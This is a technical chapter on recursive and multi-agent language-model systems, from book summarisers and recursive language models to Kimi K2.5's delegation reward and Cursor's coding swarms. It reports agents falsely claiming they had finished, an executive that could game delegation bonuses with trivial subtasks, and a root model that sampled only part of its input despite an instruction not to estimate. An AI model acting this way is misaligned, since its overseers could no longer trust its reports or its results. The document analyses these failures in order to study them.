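If a text is short enough, their program has the model summarise it. Otherwise the program cuts the text into pieces, applies the same rule to each piece, and has the model summarise the summaries. An average book gives about 200 passages of some 600 tokens each. The model summarises each passage, then combines the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which leaves about 20. It combines those in groups of up to eight, which leaves about three, and turns these into the summary of the book. This takes roughly 224 calls to the model, 200 of them to summarise the original passages.

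A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit. This slows the process, because the model has to summarize the earlier passages first.

The cuts also made it practical for people to teach the model. Reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took another hour. At a single node, the person reads only what the model was given, either one passage or a dozen short summaries. Reading a passage took about two and a half minutes, and the person then needed about four minutes to write a summary or one and a half to compare two. The model first learned to imitate the summaries people wrote, then improved through reinforcement learning based on people's comparisons of summaries. Every node has the same kind of task, so a person or a model could do any of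 them, whereas in the Bun rewrite a person ran the whole job. Training on just the first dozen passages of each book and their combined summary worked about as well as training on the full tree.

The weakness is that people judged each summary only against its direct input. If a summary of chapter 3 gives the wrong name for the murderer, a higher summary that repeats the name counts as accurate. Wu and colleagues therefore had to check the whole-book summaries separately. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than human-written summaries. Ratings for whole books were also well below those for any single task in the tree, because errors from every level carried into the final summary.

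Many of the summaries read like lists of events. They confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Information can also disappear even when every summary is good. If resentment between two characters builds up through small remarks, each remark may be too minor for its chapter summary, and then the resentment never reaches the root.

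One of the team's side experiments points to a partial remedy. To answer questions about a book, they added the question to the instructions at every node. The text at the root then answered correctly in 29 of 100 trials, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Including partial answers, the totals were 37 and 22. The researchers judged the answers themselves, and the program has to reprocess the whole book for each question. Still, the size of the difference suggests that workers keep more of what the root needs when they know the question.

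### A file that the model never reads whole

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model decide how to cut up the text, a choice that a programmer made in the book summariser. The harness stores the input as a variable in a programming session, where the model can run code, read the output and then write more. The root model starts with little more than the length of the input, a short extract and its instructions. It writes code that searches the input, cuts it up and sends slices to other model calls. The results are also stored in variables, and the root sees only shortened printouts. The harness returns the answer that the root marks as final.

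*Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already described sessions that start child sessions for their subtasks. A child session shares no variables with its parent, so the parent has to pass it any information it needs.

A recursive language model differs from Anthropic's lead agent mainly in that it makes its calls from inside a program. A three-line loop can send a thousand slices to a thousand workers, while a lead agent would have to write a thousand briefs. The program can also assemble an answer longer than any model could write in one go.

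One of Zhang and colleagues' examples uses the file of 3,182 quiz questions. The root model has to determine whether more of the questions call for a description or abstract concept, more call for a number, or the two kinds are equally common. The root model was Qwen3-Coder, an open programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

1. The root prints the first few lines and finds that each has a date, a user number and a question.
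2. It writes a function that asks a model which of six categories a question belongs to, and tries it out.
3. It runs a loop that takes 30 questions at a time, gets their categories from a model and adds them to two counters.
4. It compares the counters and answers that descriptions are less common.

The answer was correct and cost $0.38. Ordinary code did the adding, so the totals could be wrong only if lines were miscategorized or missed, and many may have been missed. The loop that Zhang and colleagues reproduce stops after about 1,000 questions, a limit proposed in a code comment "for better accuracy". If no other code covered the rest, the root based its answer on a third of the file, although the question included an instruction not to estimate. A sample of that size usually shows which category is more common when the difference is large, but it cannot establish a tie, which was one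 of the three permitted answers.

The root also made more calls than it needed. In batches of 30, about 34 calls cover 1,000 questions and 107 cover the whole file, but this step made 382. Whenever a batch failed, the loop went back to asking about one question at a time, which may explain the extra calls.

### What deeper recursion added

Zhang and colleagues assign depth 0 to a system whose root model makes no further model calls. At depth 1, the root can call a model on part of the problem, but that model only answers and can't divide its part further. At depth 2 or higher, a called model can open a programming session and make calls of its own. The main results use depth 1, which isn't recursion in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues also tested depth limits of 2 and 3.

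The table gives their scores with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls below it. The compaction agent summarises its context whenever it fills up. OpenCode is a programming agent that was given the input in a file.

| System | CodeQA (questions about programs) | BrowseComp-Plus (research in 1,000 documents) | OOLONG (counting by category) | OOLONG-Pairs (listing pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
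| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The research questions came with 6 to 11 million tokens of documents, far more than GPT-5 can take in, which explains its score of zero. Keeping the documents outside the context window solved most of that problem. Depth 0 scored 88%, and OpenCode, which also kept them outside, scored highest.

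Model calls mattered more on OOLONG, where nearly every line needs a judgement. Without them, the root had to rely on keywords and scored 36% instead of 56%. OOLONG-Pairs asks for every pair of users who meet some condition. In one run the root found 131 suitable users, which makes 8,515 pairs. A model would struggle to write these out, but a short loop produces them immediately, so even depth 0 beat the other kinds of system by a wide margin.

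The evidence for deeper recursion comes mainly from the pairs benchmark, where the score rose from 58% at depth 1 to 76% at depth 3, but that benchmark has only 20 questions. On OOLONG, which has 50 questions, going from depth 1 to depth 3 added the equivalent of one correct answer.

With Qwen3-Coder as the model, greater depth often lowered scores. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised its score on document research from 44.7% to 68.0% but lowered its score on OOLONG from 48% to 26%. Its best result on CodeQA, 66%, came at depth 0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to faulty code. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and at depth 2 the children also write code and make the same kind of error. A later paper, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), also concentrates on depth 1.

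Costs were modest on average but hard to predict. With GPT-5 at depth 1, the average cost per task ranged from $0.11 to $0.99 across benchmarks. On OOLONG it was $0.43, three times that of GPT-5 alone. The median run was cheaper than a plain call to GPT-5, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average. The method beat GPT-5 consistently only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens.

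A model can learn some of the root's skill from relatively few examples. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on 1,000 examples of Qwen3-Coder at work, and its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28%. They trained it only in the root's job because they saw a call at the bottom of the tree as an ordinary request.

### A whole agent at every node

A plain model call can classify a quiz question, but it can't open a file, run a test or look something up. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the repeated unit a complete agent, with its own context window, files, command line and web search. The parent agent starts each worker with a separate tool call when there are up to five subtasks, and for larger jobs it writes a script that starts all the workers at once.

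Their example is a document of 536,000 tokens with 1,772 entries. The parent writes a loop that creates one task per entry. Each worker handles its entry without access to the others, then writes a record in JSON, a standard text format with named fields. A record might contain the entry's number and category. The script waits for every worker to finish, collects the records and prints a total, which is all the parent receives. Because the fields are fixed, a program can count the records without interpreting any prose. It could also detect that only 1,771 records had arrived, although it couldn't tell whether a category was right.

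Lumer and colleagues tested the system on 199 questions from a part of OOLONG, with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the whole input | 59.2 |
| Recursive language model with GPT-5 | 64.4 |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with GPT-5 | 71.8 |
| Recursive agent harness with GPT-5 | 81.4 |
| Recursive agent harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8 |

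Lumer and colleagues took the first three scores from another group's paper. All the runs used the same model, so a difference in models can't explain the gain of nearly ten points over Codex, but the two groups may have used different instructions, settings or budgets. Lumer and colleagues didn't measure what their own runs cost. They explain the gap between their system and recursive language models partly by claiming that the latter can't run code, but the root in Zhang and colleagues' system mainly runs code.

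The claim of consistent gains at every length is also too strong. With GPT-5, the score was above 86% at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but 57% at 262,000, 53% at a million and 67% at 4 million. Each of these figures is based on about 15 questions, and Lumer and colleagues compare them with Codex's average over all lengths. It is therefore still unclear how the two systems compare on the longest inputs.

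Questions that asked for an exact count were among the hardest, at 69%. The benchmark multiplies the score by 0.75 for each unit by which a count is off. If workers categorise 99% of 1,772 entries correctly, they get about 18 wrong. Some of these errors cancel out, but a count that is off by four scores only about 0.32 (0.75⁴).

In this system a worker may start workers of its own, down to a default limit of three levels. Lumer and colleagues did not vary that limit, so their results don't show whether recursion below the first level helped. The standing instructions they print for workers mention files and commands but not starting further workers. They report that the parent wrote a script to start workers in every run, but their list of failures includes a few runs in which it answered directly without one. Most of those runs had long inputs, where the parent tended to treat the question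 as a search for one fact.

### Taking the tools away from the root

Parent agents are known to do work themselves when they should delegate it. ReDel is a toolkit for building agents that can start other agents, and its *EMNLP Demo Experiments* compared such systems with single agents on three benchmarks. FanOutQA contains questions that draw on many documents, TravelPlanner requires planning trips that meet a list of conditions, and WebArena consists of website tasks and was also used to test Magentic-One. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the differences between the systems matter more than their absolute scores.

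| System | FanOutQA (%) | TravelPlanner (%) | WebArena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 39.4 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o delegating, root keeps its tools | 42.9 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o delegating, root without tools | 49.4 | 2.8 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o root, GPT-3.5 workers | 25.5 | 0.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 7.7 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 delegating, root without tools | 8.7 | 0.0 | 9.2 |

Being able to delegate raised GPT-4o's score on FanOutQA by 3.5 points. Removing the root's search and browsing tools, so that it could act only through workers, increased the gain to 10 points. ReDel attributes the difference to overcommitment, the tendency of a root with tools to take on work that it should delegate. But a root without tools can't look anything up to check a report, so it has to send another worker.

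In the other rows, a GPT-4o root with cheaper GPT-3.5 workers did much better than GPT-3.5 alone but worse than GPT-4o alone on FanOutQA and WebArena. But delegation did make up for a small context window. In a further test on FanOutQA, a recursive team whose agents were each limited to 8,192 tokens scored 42.6%, slightly more than a single GPT-4o with 128,000 tokens. ReDel's results don't include token use, so some of the gains may come from using more tokens, as with Anthropic's system.

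Zhang and colleagues met the same problem with GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long problems made up of linked subproblems. A recursive system raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. The team then instructed the root to do no mathematics, give each subproblem to another call, copy the wording exactly and check every answer before building on it. The mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The instructions changed several things at once, so the ban on doing mathematics may account for only part of the improvement. Similar instructions without the programming session lowered GPT-5.2's overall score to 28.6%, because the model had nowhere to keep the subproblems separate.

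### How many calls, and when to stop

If every node above the bottom level has b children and there are d levels below the root, the number of nodes is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

With one call per node, N is also the number of calls.

| Children per node (b) | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 121 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 |
| 30 | 31 | 931 | 27,931 | 837,931 |

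Each further level multiplies the number of calls by roughly b. The counting run cost about a tenth of a cent per call. At that price, a tree with 30 children per node costs about $28 with three levels below the root and more than $800 with four. Agents cost more because they make many calls at each node. Calls multiply in the same way in Cursor's coding swarms, where planners can start further planners.

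The book summariser cannot recurse forever, because each cut makes the text shorter and the rule stops cutting when a piece is short enough. That stopping condition is the base case of the recursion. The recursion also ends quickly. One set of research documents in Zhang and colleagues' tests had 8.3 million tokens. Cutting it into ten parts, and each part into ten again, gives pieces of 83,000 tokens, which a modern model can read in one call. Two levels are therefore enough, and one would be enough if the documents were cut directly into about 70 slices of 120,000 tokens. This helps to explain why greater depth added so little on most of the benchmarks.

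A model that writes its own subtasks has no such guarantee, since it can pass on a task as large as the one it received. The harness therefore needs its own limits. In Zhang and colleagues' system, when a child requests a new session at the depth limit, the harness makes a plain model call instead. This lets the run continue, but the subtask may need more than a single call.

A depth limit doesn't restrict how many calls are made at each level. Without a warning, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks at depth 1, so Zhang and colleagues told it to put as much text as reasonable into each one. That instruction doesn't cap the number of calls, and they acknowledge that runaway costs remain a problem. Limiting the root's turns isn't enough either, because a single turn can start any number of calls. A firm limit has to cover the whole tree. For example, the harness could count every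 call and refuse new ones after 2,000. HTN-Orchestrate bounds its tree more directly by allowing four children per split and two levels below the root, so the tree can't exceed 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 nodes.

The root also has to detect when it has finished. In the run with 131 users, Qwen3-Coder had its list of pairs in a variable after the first step. It tried to return the list, but the harness did not accept the attempt. It then checked the list, rebuilt it several times with new calls, and finally wrote out its own answer, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their instructions didn't suit this model and that nobody had trained it for the role. When they collected its runs for training, they found that it had misused one of the two commands for returning an answer in 16% of turns and the other in 13%.

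### How a misread instruction travels down

Suppose the root must count the quiz questions that have a number as their answer. It gives a tenth of the file to each of ten children, but one child prompts its own workers to count questions that contain a number. Those workers wrongly leave out "What is the unemployment rate?" and wrongly include "Who won the 1998 World Cup?" They follow the child's instruction correctly, the child adds up their counts correctly, and the root receives a plausible total with no sign of the error.

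The damage depends on where the misreading happens. With ten children per node and three levels below the root, a mistake in a bottom node affects one of a thousand slices. A mistake by one of the root's children affects a hundred slices, and a mistake by the root affects all of them. If each child independently has a 2% chance of misreading its instructions, on average about 6% of the bottom nodes will work from a distorted brief (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06). These nodes tend to be clustered under the same parent. In nearly one run in five, at least one of the root's ten children misreads its brief, which affects at least a hundred slices (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). Comparing workers under the same parent won't reveal these mistakes, because the workers all agree.

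The safest remedy is to pass the original wording all the way down, as Zhang and colleagues' instructions for LongCoT-mini require and as Wu and colleagues did with their questions about books. Repeating a 200-token question in every call adds about 222,000 tokens to a tree of 1,111 calls. A parent can also check a few of the lowest-level records against the original question. In the example, checking how one worker had treated the unemployment question would expose the mistake, but only if the harness keeps the individual records and the parent reads some of them instead of just the total.

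## Kimi K2.5: training a model to delegate in parallel

Anthropic rewrote its lead agent's instructions to correct bad habits, which works only once somebody has noticed them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead used reinforcement learning to train an open model to delegate, and the reward determined when delegation was worthwhile. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes how the model learned whether to start workers, how many to start and what to ask of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial system among those it covers whose makers had disclosed this kind of training.

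Moonshot calls the result Agent Swarm. The executive has one tool for creating a worker and another for giving it a task. It invents roles as needed, such as a physics researcher or a fact checker, instead of picking from a list. According to the launch post on the Kimi website, a swarm can have up to 100 workers and make 1,500 tool calls. For the next version, K2.6, the survey gives limits of 300 workers and 4,000 steps, based on Moonshot's own product material.

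### Why the workers stay frozen

This training updates only the executive. The workers run on fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage, which Moonshot calls "frozen."

For each problem, the training program collects several attempts and scores them. It then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Training a team adds the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding whose choices led to the score. Suppose a question asks which of three companies grew fastest, and the executive sends a worker to look up each one. Two workers report correctly, but the third copies a figure from the wrong year, and the final answer is wrong. If the program adjusted every agent by the final score, it would discourage the choices of the two workers that were right. On another question, a wrong figure might not affect the ranking, and the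 program would then reward the worker that made the mistake.

With the workers frozen, training treats their reports as text for the executive to read, like pages from a search engine, and not as decisions to adjust. The executive still loses reward when a worker copies the wrong figure, so some of the noise remains. But the workers' habits stay the same throughout training, so the executive can learn to handle them, for instance by asking for the year beside each figure. Moonshot also froze the workers to avoid unstable training. If they were learning too, a brief that suited them early on might not suit them later.

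Dayan and Hinton's feudal hierarchy handled credit assignment by rewarding each level for obeying the level above. Moonshot's workers are frozen and get no reward, so this training can't make them better at their own tasks. But the coordinator can learn to delegate without the workers learning at the same time, whereas models trained to message each other as equals must each adapt to others that are also changing. To save computing power, training starts with small models as workers and switches to larger ones later.

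### Paying for delegation, then stopping the payments

The reward for an attempt has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

- r_perf measures whether the whole task succeeded and how good the result is.
- r_parallel is a bonus for starting workers.
- r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the workers complete.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two bonuses.

The first bonus is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the executive learns to do everything itself. The second is meant to prevent spurious parallelism, where the executive starts many workers just to earn the first bonus, without dividing the task sensibly.

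Moonshot doesn't publish the bonuses' weights or exact formulas, but invented numbers can show how the bonuses interact. Suppose both weights are 0.3, a right answer earns 1, and starting ten workers earns the full starting bonus. The last three columns give the average reward.

| What the executive does | Chance of a right answer | Success only | With starting bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
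| Works alone | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Starts ten workers on vague subtasks, two of which finish, and does the real work itself | 30% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Starts ten workers on useful subtasks, nine of which finish, but combines the reports badly | 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

If the reward counts only success, useful delegation earns the least at first because the executive isn't yet good at combining reports. The executive would therefore learn to work alone and never get the practice. With the starting bonus alone, delegating the vague subtasks earns the most. Adding the second bonus makes useful delegation earn the most, so the executive can improve at it.

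The executive could still exploit this reward by giving its ten workers trivial subtasks, such as looking up today's date. All ten would finish, and the executive would earn 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.90, more than for useful delegation. Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero over the course of training, so that eventually only the result of the whole task counts. If the executive has by then learned to combine reports well enough to succeed 60% of the time, useful delegation earns 0.60 and the alternatives only 0.30. If it hasn't, it may go back to working alone.

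Moonshot also chose training problems that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required following several lines of reasoning and combining them at the end. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose steadily during training. The rise in parallel work is weak evidence that delegation helped, since the reward initially included a bonus for it. Moonshot reports no experiment that removes one of the bonuses, so how much each one helped is unknown.

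### Counting only the slowest worker

Moonshot limits each attempt by its critical steps, a measure based on the critical path. It divides a run into stages. In each stage, the executive either uses a tool itself or starts a group of workers and waits for all of them:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

S_main(t) is the number of steps the executive takes in stage t, usually one. S_sub,i(t) is the number worker i takes, and only the largest S_sub,i(t) in each stage counts.

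Suppose the executive starts three workers that need 4, 6 and 20 steps, then writes the answer in one step. The first stage counts as 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps and the second as 1, for a total of 22. The table compares this with other ways to run the same job.

| Arrangement | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers at once (4, 6 and 20 steps) | (1 + 20) + 1 = 22 | 32 |
| The two short subtasks first, then the long one | (1 + 6) + (1 + 20) + 1 = 29 | 33 |
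| The same work divided evenly (10, 10 and 10 steps) | (1 + 10) + 1 = 12 | 32 |
| The executive working alone | 30 + 1 = 31 | 31 |
| The first arrangement plus 20 useless workers with 5 steps each | (1 + 20) + 1 = 22 | 132 |

An executive under this limit has a reason to divide the longest subtask, because adding workers elsewhere does not reduce the number of critical steps. The last row shows that the measure does not penalise fake parallelism, only fails to reward it, contrary to the survey's claim. The useless workers add no critical steps as long as they finish before the slowest worker, although their 100 extra steps still cost money. The measure also counts every step equally, whether the worker reads a long document or runs a quick search.

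### What the swarm gained

Moonshot tested the swarm on three benchmarks. One, WideSearch, asks for long lists of facts and is scored by item-level F1, which falls when items are missing or wrong. Another, which Moonshot wrote itself, includes mass downloads, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 swarm | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
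|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 37.0 | 77.9 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 76.2 | not reported |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 | 45.8 | not reported |

About four-fifths of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp disappears when the single agent has a simple way to deal with a full context window. The single agent in the table failed automatically whenever it ran out of context. Moonshot also tested a single agent that discarded its history when the window filled up and carried on, and this one scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. That gap would be about 44 questions if Moonshot used all 1,266.

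The swarm could also do more work. According to the launch post, the executive could take up to 15 steps in the BrowseComp test and each worker up to 100, so ten workers could take 1,000 steps between them. Moonshot doesn't report how many tokens either system used in total, or how a swarm with the same workers but an untrained executive would have scored. The results support using a swarm for wide searches, but they don't show how much of the gain came from training the executive.

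The speed figures come from WideSearch. The swarm was three times as fast as the single agent at reaching a score of 30%, and 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70%. Over this range, the single agent's time rose from 1.8 to 7.0 units and the swarm's rose from 0.6 to 1.6, though *Kimi K2.5* describes the swarm's time as nearly constant. It is unclear what Moonshot measured, because the technical report calls these figures execution time, whereas the launch post calls them reductions in critical steps that translate into savings of "up to" 4.5 times in wall-clock time. The post separately claims an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, which would make the swarm five times as fast, but doesn't name the tasks.

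### The Conductor: a small model that directs larger ones

A trained executive can be much smaller than its workers. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to direct GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models.

The Conductor writes its whole plan in advance as three lists of equal length: the subtasks, the worker for each, and the earlier answers each worker may see. In one example, the task is counting the stretches of a list that contain every distinct value in it. The Conductor assigns one model to find an efficient algorithm. It then assigns another to write the algorithm in Python and gives it the first model's answer. The last worker's answer goes to the user unchecked unless the plan includes a check. Some plans have subtasks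 that could run in parallel, but Nielsen and colleagues ran every plan one step at a time.

The reward is 0 for a plan that the program can't read, 0.5 for a readable plan that leads to a wrong answer, and 1 for a plan that leads to a right answer. As with K2.5, the workers stay fixed during training. A bonus for delegation is unnecessary because the Conductor can answer only by delegating. Training used 960 problems and ran for 200 rounds. Each round included four problems, with 64 plans for each problem.

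The Conductor's early plans contained sensible subtasks but didn't use helpful forms of cooperation such as checking. Later, it often had one worker make a plan, another carry it out and a third verify the result. It typically used two workers for multiple-choice questions and three or four for programming problems. Nobody prescribed these numbers, but the patterns didn't come from the reward alone, because the Conductor's prompt also contained detailed instructions and sample plans. The Conductor scored 64.3% on programming when the samples were based on different kinds of task from those in training and testing, and 58.3% when they were based on the same kinds.

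A smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same workers but scored lower on programming. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better briefs, which suggests that delegating well takes more than choosing the right worker.

When the workers could reason at length, the Conductor beat the best of them by small margins. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, it scored 87.5%, compared with 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference of about five questions. The gap was wider when the workers had to keep their reasoning to a minimum. With that limit, the Conductor scored 66.7% on a 30-problem mathematics competition, compared with 46.7% for the best worker. The Conductor used about three model calls per problem, so some of this gain may come from the extra calls. But on the kinds of task it had trained on, it also beat every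 worker given up to five turns to revise its own answer.

After a short extra round of training, the Conductor could name itself as a worker. It then received its own earlier plan and the last worker's answer, and could either return that answer or write a new plan. This gave it a chance to check whether the goal had been met, which it didn't have before. Unlike the book summariser's recursive calls, the second call deals with the same problem rather than a smaller part of it. The harness limits how many times the Conductor can call itself.

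The gains were small. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, or about three more problems out of 148. The gain on GPQA Diamond was two questions, and the score in the mathematics competition didn't change. After GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly in the first attempts at BigCodeBench, the new plans relied more on Claude and Gemini, a correction that an executive can't make if it writes its plan only once.

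### AOrchestra: a worker in four parts

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, define a worker as a tuple (I, C, T, M):

- I is the instruction, including what counts as success.
- C is the context, meaning the earlier findings that the worker needs.
- T is the set of tools it may use.
- M is the model it runs on.

For example, to find a company's revenue, the executive might pass on the address of a filing that an earlier worker found, allow the new worker only a document reader, and choose a cheap model. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines workers by nearly the same four parts. Anthropic's advice on briefs already covered the first three, but here the executive also chooses the model for each subtask.

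AOrchestra's executive can only delegate or finish, so, like the root without tools in ReDel's experiments, it can't take over the work. It starts one worker at a time and has up to ten attempts.

Ruan and colleagues tested how much context a worker should receive on 50 GAIA questions. The score was 86% when workers received only an instruction, 84% when they received the executive's entire context, and 96% when they received selected parts of it. This result goes against Yan's early advice to share full records, but he was writing about programming, and the best and worst results differ by only six questions.

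The main results come from an executive without special training. With Gemini 3 Flash as both executive and worker, AOrchestra scored 80.0% on GAIA, compared with 66.1% for the best rival using the same model. It also led by 52.9% to 34.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. (The paper's text gives this lead as 64.29 points, which doesn't match its table.) But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the worker, AOrchestra scored 76% on SWE-bench Verified, while a simple programming agent using DeepSeek alone scored 84%. AOrchestra also cost an average of $0.79 per GAIA question with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with $0.07 for a basic single agent using the same model.

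To train an executive, Ruan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash direct workers in 2,000 runs, then used supervised learning, without reinforcement learning, to teach the much smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate its decisions. This avoids the credit assignment problem because Qwen3-8B gets an example to copy for every decision, but it may also copy Gemini's bad habits.

Unlike Moonshot, they report scores for the same executive before and after training. With the same workers, Qwen3-8B rose from 57.0% to 68.5% on GAIA, which is 19 more questions out of 165 and half the gap to Gemini's 80.0%. The trained executive also made 56% more attempts, and the cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68, so some of the improvement may come from trying more times rather than from writing better briefs.

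Ruan and colleagues also tried the cheaper method of rewriting the executive's instructions. Gemini was the executive, with a choice of models for the workers. Over five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 studied a few runs and revised the instructions. The score rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, a gain of only five correct answers, but the cost per question fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

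An executive can also make important choices that nobody trained or told it to make. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026), an executive and a team of specialised agents translated a theorem from quantum physics into Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step. The theorem concerns sets of matrices that describe chains of quantum particles. Two such sets in a standard form describe the same states exactly when a single change of basis turns one into the other.

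Lu and colleagues first asked the agents for a proof without supplying any literature. The agents proved a special case using the Skolem–Noether theorem, an algebraic result that physicists don't normally use for this purpose. This was practical because Lean's library already contained the algebra they needed. They couldn't prove the full theorem until Lu and colleagues supplied the main research papers. The agents then worked out a new strategy, and as the project grew, it required many smaller files and limited tasks.

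In another unprompted choice, the agents mistakenly assumed that the matrices met two normalisation conditions at once, which is generally impossible. This made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to far fewer cases. Lean accepted the proof because every step was valid, and the agents built many later results on the same assumption.

Lu and colleagues found such problems by reviewing the blueprint, a 150-page readable version of the proof, six times. They pointed out which statement was wrong but not how to fix it. The executive then assigned workers to correct it, which in this case meant reorganising many of the earlier arguments. The model fees for the whole library came to $20,206, of which Lu and colleagues attribute about $5,548 to the main theorem. Few executives have a stricter check on their subtasks than Lean, but a person still had to notice that the team was proving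 a narrower theorem than Lu and colleagues had asked for.

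## Cursor's coding swarms: two designs on the same task

The compiler, which translates a program's text into a form a machine can run, is a weaker check than Lean. It rejects parts that don't fit together but accepts a program that does the wrong thing. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has twice put large numbers of agents to work on a single program with this weaker check. In January 2026 it presented a web browser built this way. In July it had agents rebuild the database SQLite under an old and a new swarm design, with the same models and the same amount of time for each.

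Wilson Lin, the engineer behind both projects, began building the browser with a single agent. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and kept telling it to carry on. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on difficult details and announced success long before the browser worked.

### Twenty agents at the speed of three

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes a first team with no executive. All the agents had the same role. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task.

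Twenty agents working this way got about as much done as two or three, because most were waiting for the lock. Some held it too long or failed to release it. Others crashed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Remote Agent had also relied on locks, but a fixed program handled them.

Lin then let every agent read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file since the agent making the change last read it. This design was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish, and work continued for long periods without progress.

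### Planners, workers and a judge

The next design gave agents separate roles, which *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, 2026) describes in more detail. A planner wrote down the approach and the expected results. A lead agent was responsible for carrying out the plan and gave tasks to workers. When the lead agent had finished, a judge decided whether the goal was complete or the system should run another cycle. Because the judge had done none of the work, it checked the goal more independently than Magentic-One's Orchestrator, which answers questions about its own progress.

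This solved most of the coordination problems, but every cycle took as long as its slowest worker, and a plan fixed at the start could not reflect what the workers discovered. Lin therefore merged the planner into the lead agent and let it plan as it went. He also removed the judge, because the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end.

The lead agent now had to plan, explore, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the job was done. It slept at random, stopped running agents, did work itself and claimed to have finished when it hadn't. Lin blames these failures on the number of jobs it had. A separate judge could also have caught the false claims of completion.

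In the final design, a root planner owned the whole goal and wrote no code. It could hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which owned that part and could start subplanners of its own. Workers each took one task, worked on a separate copy of the code without contact with other workers, and sent back a handoff with their results, doubts and discoveries. A planner that considered its part finished still received these handoffs and could resume planning. (Lin's January post still presents the judge as part of the working system, while his February history drops it before this stage.)

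Lin also removed an integrator, an agent that checked every change before it entered the shared code. Hundreds of workers had been queuing for it. After its removal, workers merged their own changes, and Lin tolerated a small, steady rate of errors. When he had required every commit (a saved set of changes) to be flawless, a single typo could hold up the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. He thinks a release would need a separate, clean copy of the code and a final round of repairs.

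### A browser that mostly worked

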